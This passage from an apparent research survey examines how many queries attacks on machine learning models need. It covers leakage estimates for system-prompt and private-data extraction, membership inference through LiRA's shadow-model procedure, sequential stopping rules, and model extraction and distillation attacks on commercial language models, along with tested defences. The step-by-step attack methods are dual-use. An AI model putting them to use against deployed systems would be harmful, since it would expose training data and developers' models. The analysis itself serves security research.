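When replies are noisy, the number of queries needed includes a log(1/ε) term, which Naghshvar and Javidi divide by a divergence rather than by the information gain. If one reply in ten is wrong, the divergence is 2.54 bits and the information gain is 0.53 bits, a ratio of almost 5, and the ratio grows without limit as replies become more reliable. Kaneko and Baldwin understate this difference when they say that the two quantities differ by a factor between 1 and 2.

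*Spore* (2026), a paper on extracting private data from language models, already uses the formula to convert the rate at which errors fall into bits leaked per query, and reports more than 1 bit per query for GPT-5.4. But the converted figure can differ from the number of bits actually leaked. In a majority vote on the noisy bit, each extra answer eventually multiplies the error by about 0.6, which the formula would convert to 0.74 bits per answer, although each answer provides at most 0.53.

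A further problem is that Kaneko and Baldwin's leakage estimates may be too low. Dividing by too small a leakage gives too large a minimum number of queries, so a developer who relied on that minimum could believe a system was safer than it was. The estimates are therefore not conservative for this purpose, although MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the researchers' university, describes them as "conservative but still approximations".

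### Measuring success or measuring the secret

The slopes could still describe a real regularity even though the proof fails. Their meaning depends on the target, T. In the theory, T is a hidden quantity that stays fixed while the attacker asks about it, but in the experiments T is whether an attempt succeeded, which has no value until the model replies.

A reply that reproduces a whole system prompt may reveal hundreds of bits about the prompt, but no reply can reveal more than 1 bit about whether the attempt succeeded. The measured leakage is the information about success, so dividing by it does not give the number of queries needed to learn the prompt.

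A slope near −1 can also arise without any learning. An attacker might retry after each failure with the same chance of success every time, and see from each reply whether the attempt worked. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the attacker needs 1,000 attempts on average, and each reply provides 0.011 bits about success. If the chance is 1 in 100, the attacker needs 100 attempts on average, and each reply provides 0.081 bits. On log-log axes, a line through these two points has a slope of about −1.2. Measured slopes between −0.97 and −1.03 are closer to the predicted −1, but they are weak evidence that information about the hidden prompt determines how many queries an attack needs.

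The contrast with non-adaptive attacks is partly a result of the experimental design. Those attacks ignore token probabilities, so showing them can raise the estimated leakage but cannot reduce the number of queries. This flattens the slope regardless of what the theory predicts. Attackers who see token probabilities or reasoning text need far fewer queries, and this finding doesn't depend on the formula because it comes directly from counting queries.

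Some researchers measure uncertainty about the secret itself. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight models a random two-digit number to keep confidential. An outsider starts with 6.64 bits of uncertainty about the number. Using the models' ordinary replies, their best method reduced this to 0.54 bits for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.06 for Claude Opus 4.6, but only to 6.62 for GPT-5.4 nano. It identified the number correctly in every test for both Gemini and Claude, so recording only whether the guess was right would not distinguish those two models. Measuring the remaining uncertainty does, because it also reflects how confident the method was in its guesses.

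These figures show how much someone could learn with one set of methods, and a better method might reveal more. Calculating a minimum number of queries instead requires an upper limit on what anyone could learn, which someone who controls the system may be able to estimate. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes a text generator with a finite set of equally likely secrets, where the software tracks the exact probability of each secret given the output. Whoever runs the software can therefore estimate the information gain directly, apart from sampling error. The estimate also includes information from the generator's internal random choices, which users do not see, so it is at least as large as what any user could learn.

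## Finding out whether a record was in the training data

In membership inference, the secret is a single yes or no. The exclusive-or example showed that planning can help find a one-bit secret, but only because the useful queries there revealed nothing on their own. Here an attacker can send the record itself, and that one query already provides evidence because models tend to give more confident answers about records they trained on. The harder problem is judging how strong that evidence is.

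### A test between two hypotheses

The attacker has to choose between two hypotheses. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) states them as "the record was not in the training data" and "it was". The *likelihood ratio* measures the evidence for the second hypothesis. It is the probability of the model's answer if the record was in the data, divided by the probability of the same answer if it was not. Using Bayes' rule, the attacker multiplies the prior odds that the record was in the data by this ratio to get the updated odds. In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that for any permitted rate of false alarms, the best test declares a record a member when the ratio exceeds a threshold.

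To calculate the ratio, the attacker needs to know how the model would answer in both cases. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Reza Shokri and colleagues estimated this with *shadow models*, which an attacker trains to resemble the target. The attacker knows which records each shadow model trained on, so they can label that model's answers "in" or "out". Shokri and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two groups of answers apart, then applied it to the target's answers.

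*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), by Samuel Yeom and colleagues, describes a much simpler attack that came surprisingly close to this one in accuracy. It labels a record a member of the training data if the model's *loss* on that record is low enough. Loss is the penalty that training is meant to reduce, and it is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability.

But some records are easy for every model. A clear photograph of a horse may have a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, while a badly labelled one may have a low loss only if it did. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, therefore estimate a separate likelihood ratio for each record. Their likelihood-ratio attack, known as LiRA, works as follows:

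1. Train many shadow models on random subsets of similar data, so that half of them train on the record in question.
2. Send the record to every shadow model and note its confidence in the correct label. A logarithmic rescaling makes these scores roughly follow a normal distribution.
3. Fit one normal curve to the scores of the models that trained on the record and another to the scores of those that did not.
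4. Send the record to the target model, and divide the height of the first curve at the target's score by the height of the second.

Suppose the scores average 4 with the record and 2 without it, both with a standard deviation of 1. A score of 4.5 from the target is then 20 times as likely if the record was in the training data. For an easier record, whose scores average 4.5 with or without it, the same score would not be evidence either way.

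### Why researchers count confident successes

Early papers usually reported an attack's accuracy on an equal mix of members and non-members. Carlini and colleagues show that this average can hide serious privacy violations. An attack that always succeeds on a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random for everyone else is right 50.05% of the time overall. An attack that is right 50.05% of the time for each person has the same accuracy but doesn't seriously violate anyone's privacy.

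The simple loss rule has a similar problem. Carlini and colleagues tested it on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small images in ten categories, and it was right 60% of the time. But it was right only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest losses, which it should have identified most reliably as members. It was always right about the 1% with the highest losses, so it could confidently identify non-members but not members.

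They recommend reporting the *true-positive rate*, the share of members that the attack identifies, at a very low *false-positive rate*, the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members. The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results for four attacks. The third, by Alexandre Sablayrolles and colleagues in 2019, sets a separate loss threshold for each record.

| Attack | Accuracy | Members identified at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
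|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold for all records | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues' classifier | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Separate threshold for each record | 56.3% | 1.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The third attack has the lowest accuracy in the table, but it finds far more members than the first two when false alarms must be rare. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that researchers still widely regard LiRA as the best black-box attack at extremely low false-positive rates.

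### Deciding when to stop

An attacker who can send several queries also has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to stop. Backward induction applies to this decision, and it came partly from the study of such decisions.

During the Second World War, the US Navy wanted to know which of two projectile designs was better. A lecture co-written by Chase Coleman quotes the economist Milton Friedman's account. The standard test fixed the number of firings in advance, at 1,000 for example. A Navy captain objected that an experienced officer could often tell which design was better after a few hundred. Friedman and his colleague W. Allen Wallis could not work out a better test, so they took the problem to the statistician Abraham Wald.

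Wald published the solution, the sequential probability ratio test, in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The experimenter starts with a likelihood ratio of 1 and multiplies it by the likelihood ratio of each new observation. The experimenter stops sampling when the product reaches an upper limit, which favours one hypothesis, or a lower limit, which favours the other.

*Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) treats the same choice as a tradeoff. At each stage, the experimenter can stop and act, risking a serious mistake, or spend resources on another observation. According to *Stopping*, a chapter of the textbook *Decision Theory*, the paper addressed limitations in Wald's proof that the test is optimal and introduced backward induction, which became the basis for dynamic programming.

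Let p be the probability that the first hypothesis is true, L₀ the loss from wrongly accepting it, L₁ the loss from wrongly accepting the second, and c the cost of an observation. Coleman's lecture writes the lowest achievable expected loss as

J(p) = min [ (1 − p) · L₀, p · L₁, c + E J(p′) ]

where p′ is the belief after the next observation and E denotes an average over its possible results. The three terms are the expected losses from accepting the first hypothesis, accepting the second and continuing. The best rule accepts the first hypothesis when p is above one threshold, accepts the second when p is below another, and otherwise continues.

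For example, suppose a coin lands heads either 3/4 or 1/4 of the time, and both possibilities are equally likely at first. Each flip adds 5 to the loss, and a wrong guess adds 100. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favors heads by 3, and each tail divides them by 3, so the belief depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails. The table compares the expected loss from guessing now with the expected loss from flipping again and then choosing optimally.

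| Lead | Probability of the likelier bias | Guess now | Flip, with one flip left | Flip, with two left | Flip, with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 25 | 30 | 22.5 | 21 |
| 2 | 9/10 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 13.8 |

With a lead of one and only one flip remaining, the flip isn't worth taking. It will either strengthen the current guess or produce a tie, and the average chance of a mistake will still be 25%. With two flips remaining, a tie is less harmful because the experimenter can flip again. The expected loss from continuing, including 5 for the next flip, is then 5 + 0.625 × 10 + 0.375 × 30 = 22.5, which is less than the 25 from guessing.

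With no limit on flips, the best rule is to keep flipping until one side leads by two. This is Wald's test with limits of 9 and 1/9. It takes 3.2 flips on average and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, so the total expected loss is 26. Someone who looked only one flip ahead would stop after the first flip, with an expected loss of 30. Always flipping five times would give the wrong answer slightly more often, 10.4% of the time.

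A membership attacker could use the same rule by assigning a penalty to each query and each kind of mistake. A large penalty for false positives would raise the threshold for declaring a record a member. But LiRA needs at most a few queries per record, so stopping early saves little unless the attacker is testing a great many records.

### Why more answers from one model are not like more coin flips

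The stopping rule relies on the flips being independent once the bias is fixed. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, points out that infinitely many such observations would allow a decision with no chance of error. Queries to a trained model don't have this property, which is the third of the five planning assumptions.

If a classifier always returns the same answer to the same image, an attacker learns nothing new by repeating a query. Slightly altered copies of the image can get different answers, but these all come from one model, whose behaviour also depends on the rest of its training data and on random choices during training. A model trained on many similar images may be confident about this image and every altered copy even if it never saw the image in training, and averaging the answers to more queries cannot remove this error.

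Suppose membership raises the score by 1 on average. Differences between models shift it with a standard deviation of 1, and each query adds its own independent error, also with a standard deviation of 1. If all these quantities follow normal distributions and membership is equally likely either way, the attacker's chance of guessing correctly is:

| Number of queries | One target model | If every answer came from a newly trained model |
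|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.8% | 63.8% |
| 10 | 68.3% | 86.8% |
| 100 | 69.1% | 99.98% |

In the first case, no number of queries can raise the chance above 69.1%. An attacker who used Wald's test as if the answers were independent would become far too confident and stop with the wrong answer too often.

In principle, the attacker could restore independence by making the rest of the training data part of the secret, as the planner in the exclusive-or problem treats both bits as the secret. But the list of possible secrets would then contain every training set the developer might have used.

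New versions of a model can provide information that repeated queries cannot. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) studies an attacker who sees the successive outputs of a system that keeps receiving new data, and finds that the sequence allows tighter measurements of private information leakage than the final model alone. The analysis assumes that the attacker fully knows the training process, so it is not a black-box result.

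### The other planning assumptions

Membership inference fits the first assumption unusually well because there are only two possible secrets. The attacker still needs a prior, and the equal mix of members and non-members used in most experiments may be unrealistic. Suppose only one candidate in a hundred is a member. At the rates in the CIFAR-10 table, LiRA would correctly identify 84 of 1,000 members and wrongly flag 99 of 99,000 non-members, so more than half of the records it flagged would be non-members.

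The second assumption, that the answer probabilities are known, is the most demanding. *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) describes an attacker who builds shadow models using information about the target's data distribution, training algorithm and architecture. An outsider may have to guess all three. Carlini and colleagues found that shadow models trained on entirely separate data worked equally well if the data came from the same distribution, and that using a similar but incorrect architecture had a minimal effect. The attack became weaker when the shadow models' data came from a different source. Among the training choices they varied, the most important to guess correctly was how the developer altered images, for example by flipping or shifting them.

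An image classifier accepts an enormous number of images, so the fourth assumption fails if the attacker considers all of them. Attackers avoid this by using only the record and close variations of it. The fifth assumption is easier to satisfy, because one ordinary query gives a defender little to react to. But a developer can act before any query by training the model with *differential privacy*, which mathematically limits the influence of any one record.

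### One query compared with several

Carlini and colleagues added the parts of their attack one at a time, so readers can compare the value of extra queries with that of calibration. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 members identified at a 0.1% false-positive rate. All results use rescaled scores.

| How the attacker interprets the scores | One query | Several queries |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all records | 0.1% | 0.1% |
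| Separate likelihood ratio for each record | 5.6% | 8.4% |

Extra queries did not help until the attacker could interpret the answers. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) likewise concludes that adjusting the threshold to each record greatly improves membership inference. Even a less compute-intensive version of LiRA, which trains no shadow models on the record and so estimates only the "out" curve, identified 7.1% of members with several queries.

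Extra queries also soon stop helping. The attacker added queries with mirrored and shifted copies of the image, like those the model might have seen in training. Adding the mirror image raised the true-positive rate from 5.6% to 7.5%. Using 18 versions raised it to 8.4%, and using all 162 raised it no further. Carlini and colleagues also tested an older attack that sends a model 100 copies of an image with random noise added, and found no improvement at low false-positive rates.

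In *Canary in a Coalmine*, Wen, Bansal and colleagues (2022) used shadow models to design the queries as well as to interpret the answers. They adjusted copies of an image so that models trained on the original would respond as differently as possible from models trained without it. Each test used ten queries per image, 64 shadow models and 5,000 images, and the results are averages over five runs. The table gives true-positive rates at a 1% false-positive rate, so its numbers can't be compared with those above.

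| Data | LiRA | Designed queries |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 17.84% | 21.98% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 53.92% | 56.83% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 3.95% | 5.23% |

On CIFAR-10, random changes of the same size gave 17.87%, almost the same as LiRA, so the improvement came from the design of the queries. But the design also depends on how well the shadow models represent the target, just as planning depends on accurate answer tables. When Wen and colleagues let the queries change freely, they found images that perfectly separated the shadow models used to design them but gave random results on other models, so they had to keep the queries close to the original image.

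Wen and colleagues designed their ten queries without using the target's answers, so the order makes no difference once the attacker has sent them all. An adaptive attacker might decide after fewer queries, or use early answers to design better ones, but this experiment tests neither possibility.

### Results on language models

Most researchers can't afford to pretrain a large language model even once, so attacks that need dozens of shadow models are impractical. Many studies have therefore used attacks that don't need them, such as comparing the model's loss on a text with its loss on slightly altered versions. In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) asked whether these attacks performed poorly because they lacked shadow models or because the task itself was too hard.

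They trained more than 4,000 models with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. The experiments used over 50 million texts from C4, a large collection of web pages, while earlier studies used fewer than 100,000 texts. Each model trained on a random half of the texts in its experiment, so every text had some shadow models that trained on it and some that didn't. Most of the attacks used 128 shadow models and took the loss on each text as the score.

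Hayes and colleagues mainly report the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen member receives a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. When the models saw each text once and had an amount of training data suited to their size, LiRA always beat guessing but never reached 0.7:

| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
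| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

Repeating data during training affected vulnerability more clearly than model size, which had no consistent effect. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.744 when trained twice on half of the data, compared with 0.620 when trained once on all of it. Ten passes through the data raised the AUC of a 140-million-parameter model from 0.573 to 0.797.

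An AUC above 0.5 can also make individual decisions look more reliable than they are. When Hayes and colleagues varied the randomness in training, many decisions about particular texts changed so often that they were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips. More queries to one model cannot remove this error.

Earlier papers sometimes reported AUCs of about 0.8 for attacks on language models. Hayes and colleagues explain that these studies often used texts written after a model's training cutoff as non-members. Newer texts can differ in topic and vocabulary, so an attack may succeed by recognizing their age. In controlled tests, the same kinds of attack often barely outperform guessing.

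Identifying a member is also much easier than making the model reproduce it. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as the most likely members for the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members. Hayes and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of extracting even the most easily reproduced of them.

Newer work reports the same difficulty. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) attributes it to the size of the training data and to the overlap between models' answers for members and non-members. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* finds that LiRA's success depends strongly on how much higher a model's loss is on new data than on its training data. Training methods that reduce overfitting narrow this gap and significantly weaken the attack.

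For image classifiers, calibration limits the attack far more than the order of the queries does. Calibration is also the immediate obstacle for an outsider who wants to test a commercial language model but cannot afford to train shadow models. Hayes and colleagues could afford them, but increasing the number of shadow models trained on each text from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%. Once the attacker has enough shadow models, the remaining limit is how little the model's loss reveals about one text among millions that it was trained on only once.

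## Copying a model through its answers

Someone copying a model may want billions of numbers, whereas a membership attacker wants only one bit. Still, a few queries are enough to recover some models completely. The number of queries needed and the benefit of choosing them carefully depend on what the attacker counts as a copy.

### Parameters, function and usefulness

The most demanding goal is to recover the model's parameters. Often no number of queries can do this, because different parameters can produce exactly the same outputs. For example, swapping two units in a layer of a neural network, along with their connections, changes the list of parameters but none of the answers, so no query can distinguish the two versions.

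Reproducing the function is a weaker goal. In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) call a copy *functionally equivalent* if it gives the same output as the original for every possible input. They measure partial success by *fidelity*, the share of test inputs on which the copy and the original agree.

Many attackers want only a model that does the same job well. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) calls this goal accuracy and distinguishes it from fidelity to the original. A copy that corrects some of the original's mistakes is more accurate but less faithful.

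Each goal requires the planner to measure uncertainty differently. An attacker who wants the whole function must account for every input on which the candidate models differ, but one who only wants a useful imitation can ignore inputs that nobody will ever send, even if the answers would reveal a lot about the parameters.

### Two textbook cases

Suppose a lender's model approves every applicant whose score is above a secret cutoff between 0 and 1, and an attacker who sees only "approved" or "refused" wants to locate the cutoff to one part in a thousand. An adaptive attacker can halve the remaining range with each query and needs 10 queries, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. An attacker who fixes the list of queries in advance has to test all 999 boundaries between the thousand intervals, just as the fixed list for eight numbers needed seven questions. An attacker who chooses scores at random needs about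 2,000 queries on average to narrow the cutoff to an interval that small.

Now suppose the model reports an exact probability. *Logistic regression* multiplies each of d input features by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total z into a probability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + β

Anyone who sees p can calculate z, which equals ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). Each answer therefore gives one linear equation in the d + 1 unknown parameters, and d + 1 suitable inputs determine them all. With two features, the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are enough. If the answers are 0.5, 0.731 and 0.269, the values of z are 0, 1 and −1, so the constant is 0 and the weights are 1 and −1.

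The attacker can write down all three inputs in advance, and basing later inputs on earlier answers would not reduce the number of queries. If the parameters can be any real numbers, fewer than d + 1 equations always leave infinitely many solutions. With the cutoff, however, an answer gives a full bit only if the query falls in the middle of the remaining range, which the attacker can locate only by using the earlier answers.

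In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used this equation-solving method on Amazon's machine learning service to copy models they had trained as stand-ins for a victim's. Copying one model took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and copying another took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. Decision trees, which classify an input by a series of tests, do not produce such equations. For these, they used an adaptive search on another service, BigML, and needed 1,150 queries for one tree and 4,013 for another.

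Withholding the probabilities did not prevent copying. Attacks that used only labels still matched several kinds of model on more than 99% of the input space, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries as equation solving.

### One layer of a commercial language model

Large language models are much harder to copy exactly. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues give several reasons why earlier methods for neural networks do not work on these models. The models take tokens as input, which an attacker cannot change by tiny amounts, and they are orders of magnitude larger than any network researchers had extracted. They also contain components that the earlier methods cannot handle, and their outputs have limited precision.

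The researchers therefore targeted only the last layer, which converts the model's internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. For under $20, they recovered this layer from two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and confirmed that ada's internal state consisted of 1,024 numbers and babbage's of 2,048. For under $200, they found the size of the internal state of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, and they estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000.

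Even for ada and babbage, the recovered layer was not identical to the original. Carlini and colleagues prove that queries can determine the layer only up to certain transformations, because the rest of the model could be adjusted to cancel them without changing any output. Like the logistic example, the attack relies on a known mathematical structure and detailed numerical answers. In its basic form, it does not use earlier answers to choose later prompts.

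The researchers got OpenAI's permission before extracting the parameters, and they deleted the data after OpenAI helped confirm the results. They also disclosed the attack to every service they knew was vulnerable. The attack worked on services that reported token probabilities or let users adjust them, and both OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive.

### Extraction as active learning

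Choosing inputs to label is an old problem in machine learning. In *active learning*, a program selects inputs itself and asks for their labels. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* that an attacker can use such a program with the target model supplying the labels. If the program can learn any model of a given type with q queries, using inputs it makes up itself, an attacker can copy any model of that type with q queries.

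Choosing inputs also helps when copying models more complex than the single cutoff. A *linear classifier* separates two categories with a flat boundary in a space of d features. With random examples, the number of labels needed grows roughly as d/ε, where ε is the permitted error. With chosen examples and suitable assumptions about the data, it grows as d · log(1/ε). For 50 features and an error of one in a thousand, these formulas give 50,000 labels and about 500 labels, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

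Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that nine cents' worth of Amazon queries was enough to extract most linear classifiers. When the service randomly changed some of its answers, the cost rose to $3.65. At the price they list, $0.0001 per prediction, those amounts would buy 900 and 36,500 queries. The attack therefore needed about 40 times as many queries with the noise, but it was still cheap.

They also improved on an earlier adaptive attack by Tramèr and colleagues against a type of classifier with curved boundaries. Their version repeatedly queried inputs about which the current copy was least certain, and it was 5 to 224 times as efficient. For decision trees and related models, it was about as efficient as the earlier attacks, but it did not need the extra information those attacks had taken from the service.

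Querying the input whose answer the copy is least certain about is closely related to the greedy strategy. When the target always gives the same answer to the same input, the information gain equals the entropy of the answer, so a greedy questioner picks the input whose answer is hardest to predict. But computing that entropy requires a probability distribution over all the models the target might be, and one partly trained copy is a poor substitute. The copy may assign high probability to wrong answers on inputs unlike those the attacker has already queried.

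### Guarantees without a prior

Backward induction finds the best average result for a given prior. An attacker with no prior might want a guarantee that holds for every target. Khouna and colleagues provide one through *competitive analysis*, which compares the number of queries the attacker makes with the number needed by someone who already knows the model and only has to prove that it is the right one. The largest possible ratio between the two is the *competitive ratio*.

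Their method targets decision trees and other models that test one feature at a time, for example by checking whether an applicant's income is above a certain amount. The service returns a label and a *counterfactual explanation*, the nearest input that would have received a different label. A bank might use one to tell a rejected applicant what would have to change. The explanation also gives the attacker a point on the boundary between two labels. The method divides the inputs at that point and examines each part separately until no part contains a boundary.

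If feature i has sᵢ dividing points and the model has n of them in total, the competitive ratio simplifies to

(2 · (s₁ + 1) · (s₂ + 1) · … · (sₘ + 1) − 1) ÷ (2n + 1)

With one feature, the ratio is 1, so not knowing the model adds no queries in the worst case. With two features and ten dividing points on each, the ratio is 5.9. With five such features, it is about 3,200, because the method may have to check every cell of a five-dimensional grid.

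Khouna and colleagues prove that with two or more features, no method that keeps dividing the inputs in this way can guarantee a better ratio, wherever it places its queries within each part. This result applies to the worst-case target. A questioner with a good prior might know that such targets are rare, and could therefore do much better on average.

The result also concerns complete copies, where the order in which the method examines the parts does not change the total number of queries. If the attacker has to stop early, the order can affect how accurate the copy is, so planning helps an attacker with a limited query budget more than one who can finish.

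In experiments, the method needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than Tramèr and colleagues' attack on decision trees. The older attack received no counterfactual explanations and relied instead on a number identifying the branch of the tree that each input reached. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the difference came from the choice of queries.

### Does choosing queries produce a better imitation?

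To make a useful imitation of a model, an attacker usually collects its answers to many inputs and trains a new model on them. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) states that attackers can reduce the number of queries by using earlier answers to design more informative ones. The active-learning results support this for simple classifiers, but the evidence for larger models is mixed.

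The Knockoff Nets attack, published in 2019, copies image classifiers and can choose its queries adaptively. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) uses a non-adaptive version that sends a preselected set of images in random order, and still describes its performance as state of the art.

Suitable data can make up for a lack of planning. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) gave an attacker a random part of the target's own training data. The attacker sent the target only those inputs and trained a copy on the answers. The table shows the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 images and on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

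| Share of the training data | CIFAR-10 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.21% | 77.85% |
| 50% | 92.09% | 81.94% |
| Original model | 95.54% | 83.64% |

Adding queries from other sources helped attackers who had very little of this data, but it raised accuracy by at most 1.4% for an attacker who already had half of the CIFAR-10 training set.

Shafran and colleagues also tested an attack that needs no data because it generates its own images, aiming for those on which the copy and the target disagree most. The attack adapts to the target's answers, but it had a budget of 20 million queries, while CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 images. Labelling all of those images commercially would cost at most about $2,400, so the attack would be cheaper only if each query cost less than $0.00012. An attacker who needed only 3,000 suitable images could pay up to $0.80 per answer before exceeding that labelling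 cost.

The amount of detail in the answers made little difference here. Copies trained on the target's full probabilities, on its labels alone or on the correct labels from the dataset had nearly the same accuracy. Shafran and colleagues conclude that for an attacker with enough suitable data, the target serves mainly as a source of labels. The probabilities made it possible to recover the logistic model exactly, but a copy that only has to perform well can do without them.

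These experiments mainly vary where the queries come from. They do not compare adaptive and fixed selection from the same set of inputs, so they do not show how much planning could help an attacker who already has good data.

### Six attacks on language models

A benchmark released in October 2026 comes closer to an equal comparison. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six attacks on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In each attack, the attacker saw only text and used the model's answers to train a "student", which started as the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

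Four of the six attacks, SeqKD, SODA, LoRD and GAD, took their queries from the same fixed list, 80% of which were prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. SeqKD trains the student directly on the target's answers. SODA then teaches the student to prefer those answers to its own, and LoRD and GAD use more elaborate training methods. Model Leeching puts the listed queries into templates and keeps only part of each answer. QEDKS starts with a few questions, expands them with templates and asks follow-up questions about the answers. It is the only attack of the six whose queries depend on the target's earlier answers.

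In the next table, accuracy is the average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning. Fidelity measures how closely the student's text resembles the target's (higher is closer).

| Attack | Accuracy, 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 | Fidelity, 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70% | 61.10% | 60.54% | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.86% | 61.12% | 61.44% | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 |
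| Model Leeching | 61.68% | 61.05% | 56.30% | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.88% | 59.10% | 57.69% | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 |
| LoRD | – | 57.41% | – | – | 0.289 | – |
| GAD | – | 55.80% | – | – | 0.148 | – |

Increasing the number of queries from 100 to 10,000 raised SODA's accuracy by 0.58 percentage points and lowered the accuracy of the other three attacks tested at every budget. Model Leeching lost more than five points. SeqKD's and SODA's text also became much more repetitive. In the planning model, extra answers cannot do harm on average, but this is not guaranteed when they are used to train a student.

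The scores also do not measure how much the students learned from the target, because the 8-billion-parameter model could already do many of these tasks and Liu and colleagues do not report its accuracy before training. Small differences between attacks may not mean much either. For another experiment, they trained a second SeqKD student on 1,000 answers with the same pair of models, and it scored 58.29%, nearly three points below the result in the table.

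SeqKD and QEDKS provide the closest comparison between fixed and adaptive queries, since both train directly on the target's answers. With 1,000 queries, QEDKS was two points less accurate than SeqKD but slightly more faithful. With Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the target and Qwen2.5-7B as the student, QEDKS was more accurate, at 63.34% to SeqKD's 57.62%. But QEDKS trained for twice as many passes through the data and at ten times the learning rate, so these results don't isolate the effect of the queries.

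#### How the defences performed

Liu and colleagues used the Qwen models to test three defences that alter the target's answers to make them less useful for training. The table gives the students' accuracy after 1,000 queries.

| Attack | Unaltered answers | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.62% | 56.79% | 56.55% | 57.28% |
| QEDKS | 63.34% | 59.83% | 63.77% | 62.56% |
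| SODA | 57.68% | 58.26% | 57.48% | 57.09% |

The largest effect was a loss of 3.5 points, and in two of the nine cases the student did slightly better. Only Trace Rewriting reduced accuracy for all three attacks, each time by less than one point.

Other defences try to prove afterwards that a student is a copy. Three of them hide a statistical signal in the answers and look for it in the student, but they did not detect it reliably. One detector gave a p-value of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ for the QEDKS student, which seemed to be very strong evidence, but it gave almost the same value for a QEDKS student trained on answers without the signal. A fourth method, DuFFin, compares how a suspect model and the target answer a set of test questions. Its AUC was 0.167, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because it usually gave unrelated models higher scores than the real copies.

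The benchmark also includes two "adaptive attacks", which rewrite the answers after the attacker has collected them rather than choosing queries adaptively. One paraphrases the answers and the other translates them into French and back, to try to remove hidden signals. Both reduced the students' fidelity, from between 0.325 and 0.377 without rewriting to at most 0.173 with it.

### Copying on an industrial scale

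Training one model on another's answers, known as *distillation*, is also a common and legitimate way to build smaller models. Developers of commercial models object when competitors do it without permission, and they report competitors using far more queries than the academic experiments do.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Google also reported in 2026 finding a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to reproduce the reasoning of its Gemini models.

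The total number of exchanges with Claude is about 1,600 times the largest query budget in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, though the average is fewer than 700 per account. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The operators therefore adapted as new models became available, but this is much coarser than choosing each query based on the last answer. The number of exchanges does not show how much the resulting models improved.

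### The planning assumptions

Copying a model suits exact planning better than membership inference does in one respect, because the secret is the model itself. An attacker with a list of candidate models could run each one to see how it would answer any query, as Chan and Cotterell did with candidate programs, and would not need shadow models to estimate the answer probabilities. For any given model, the answers would also be independent of one another, provided the service kept no memory between queries and did not replace the model partway through.

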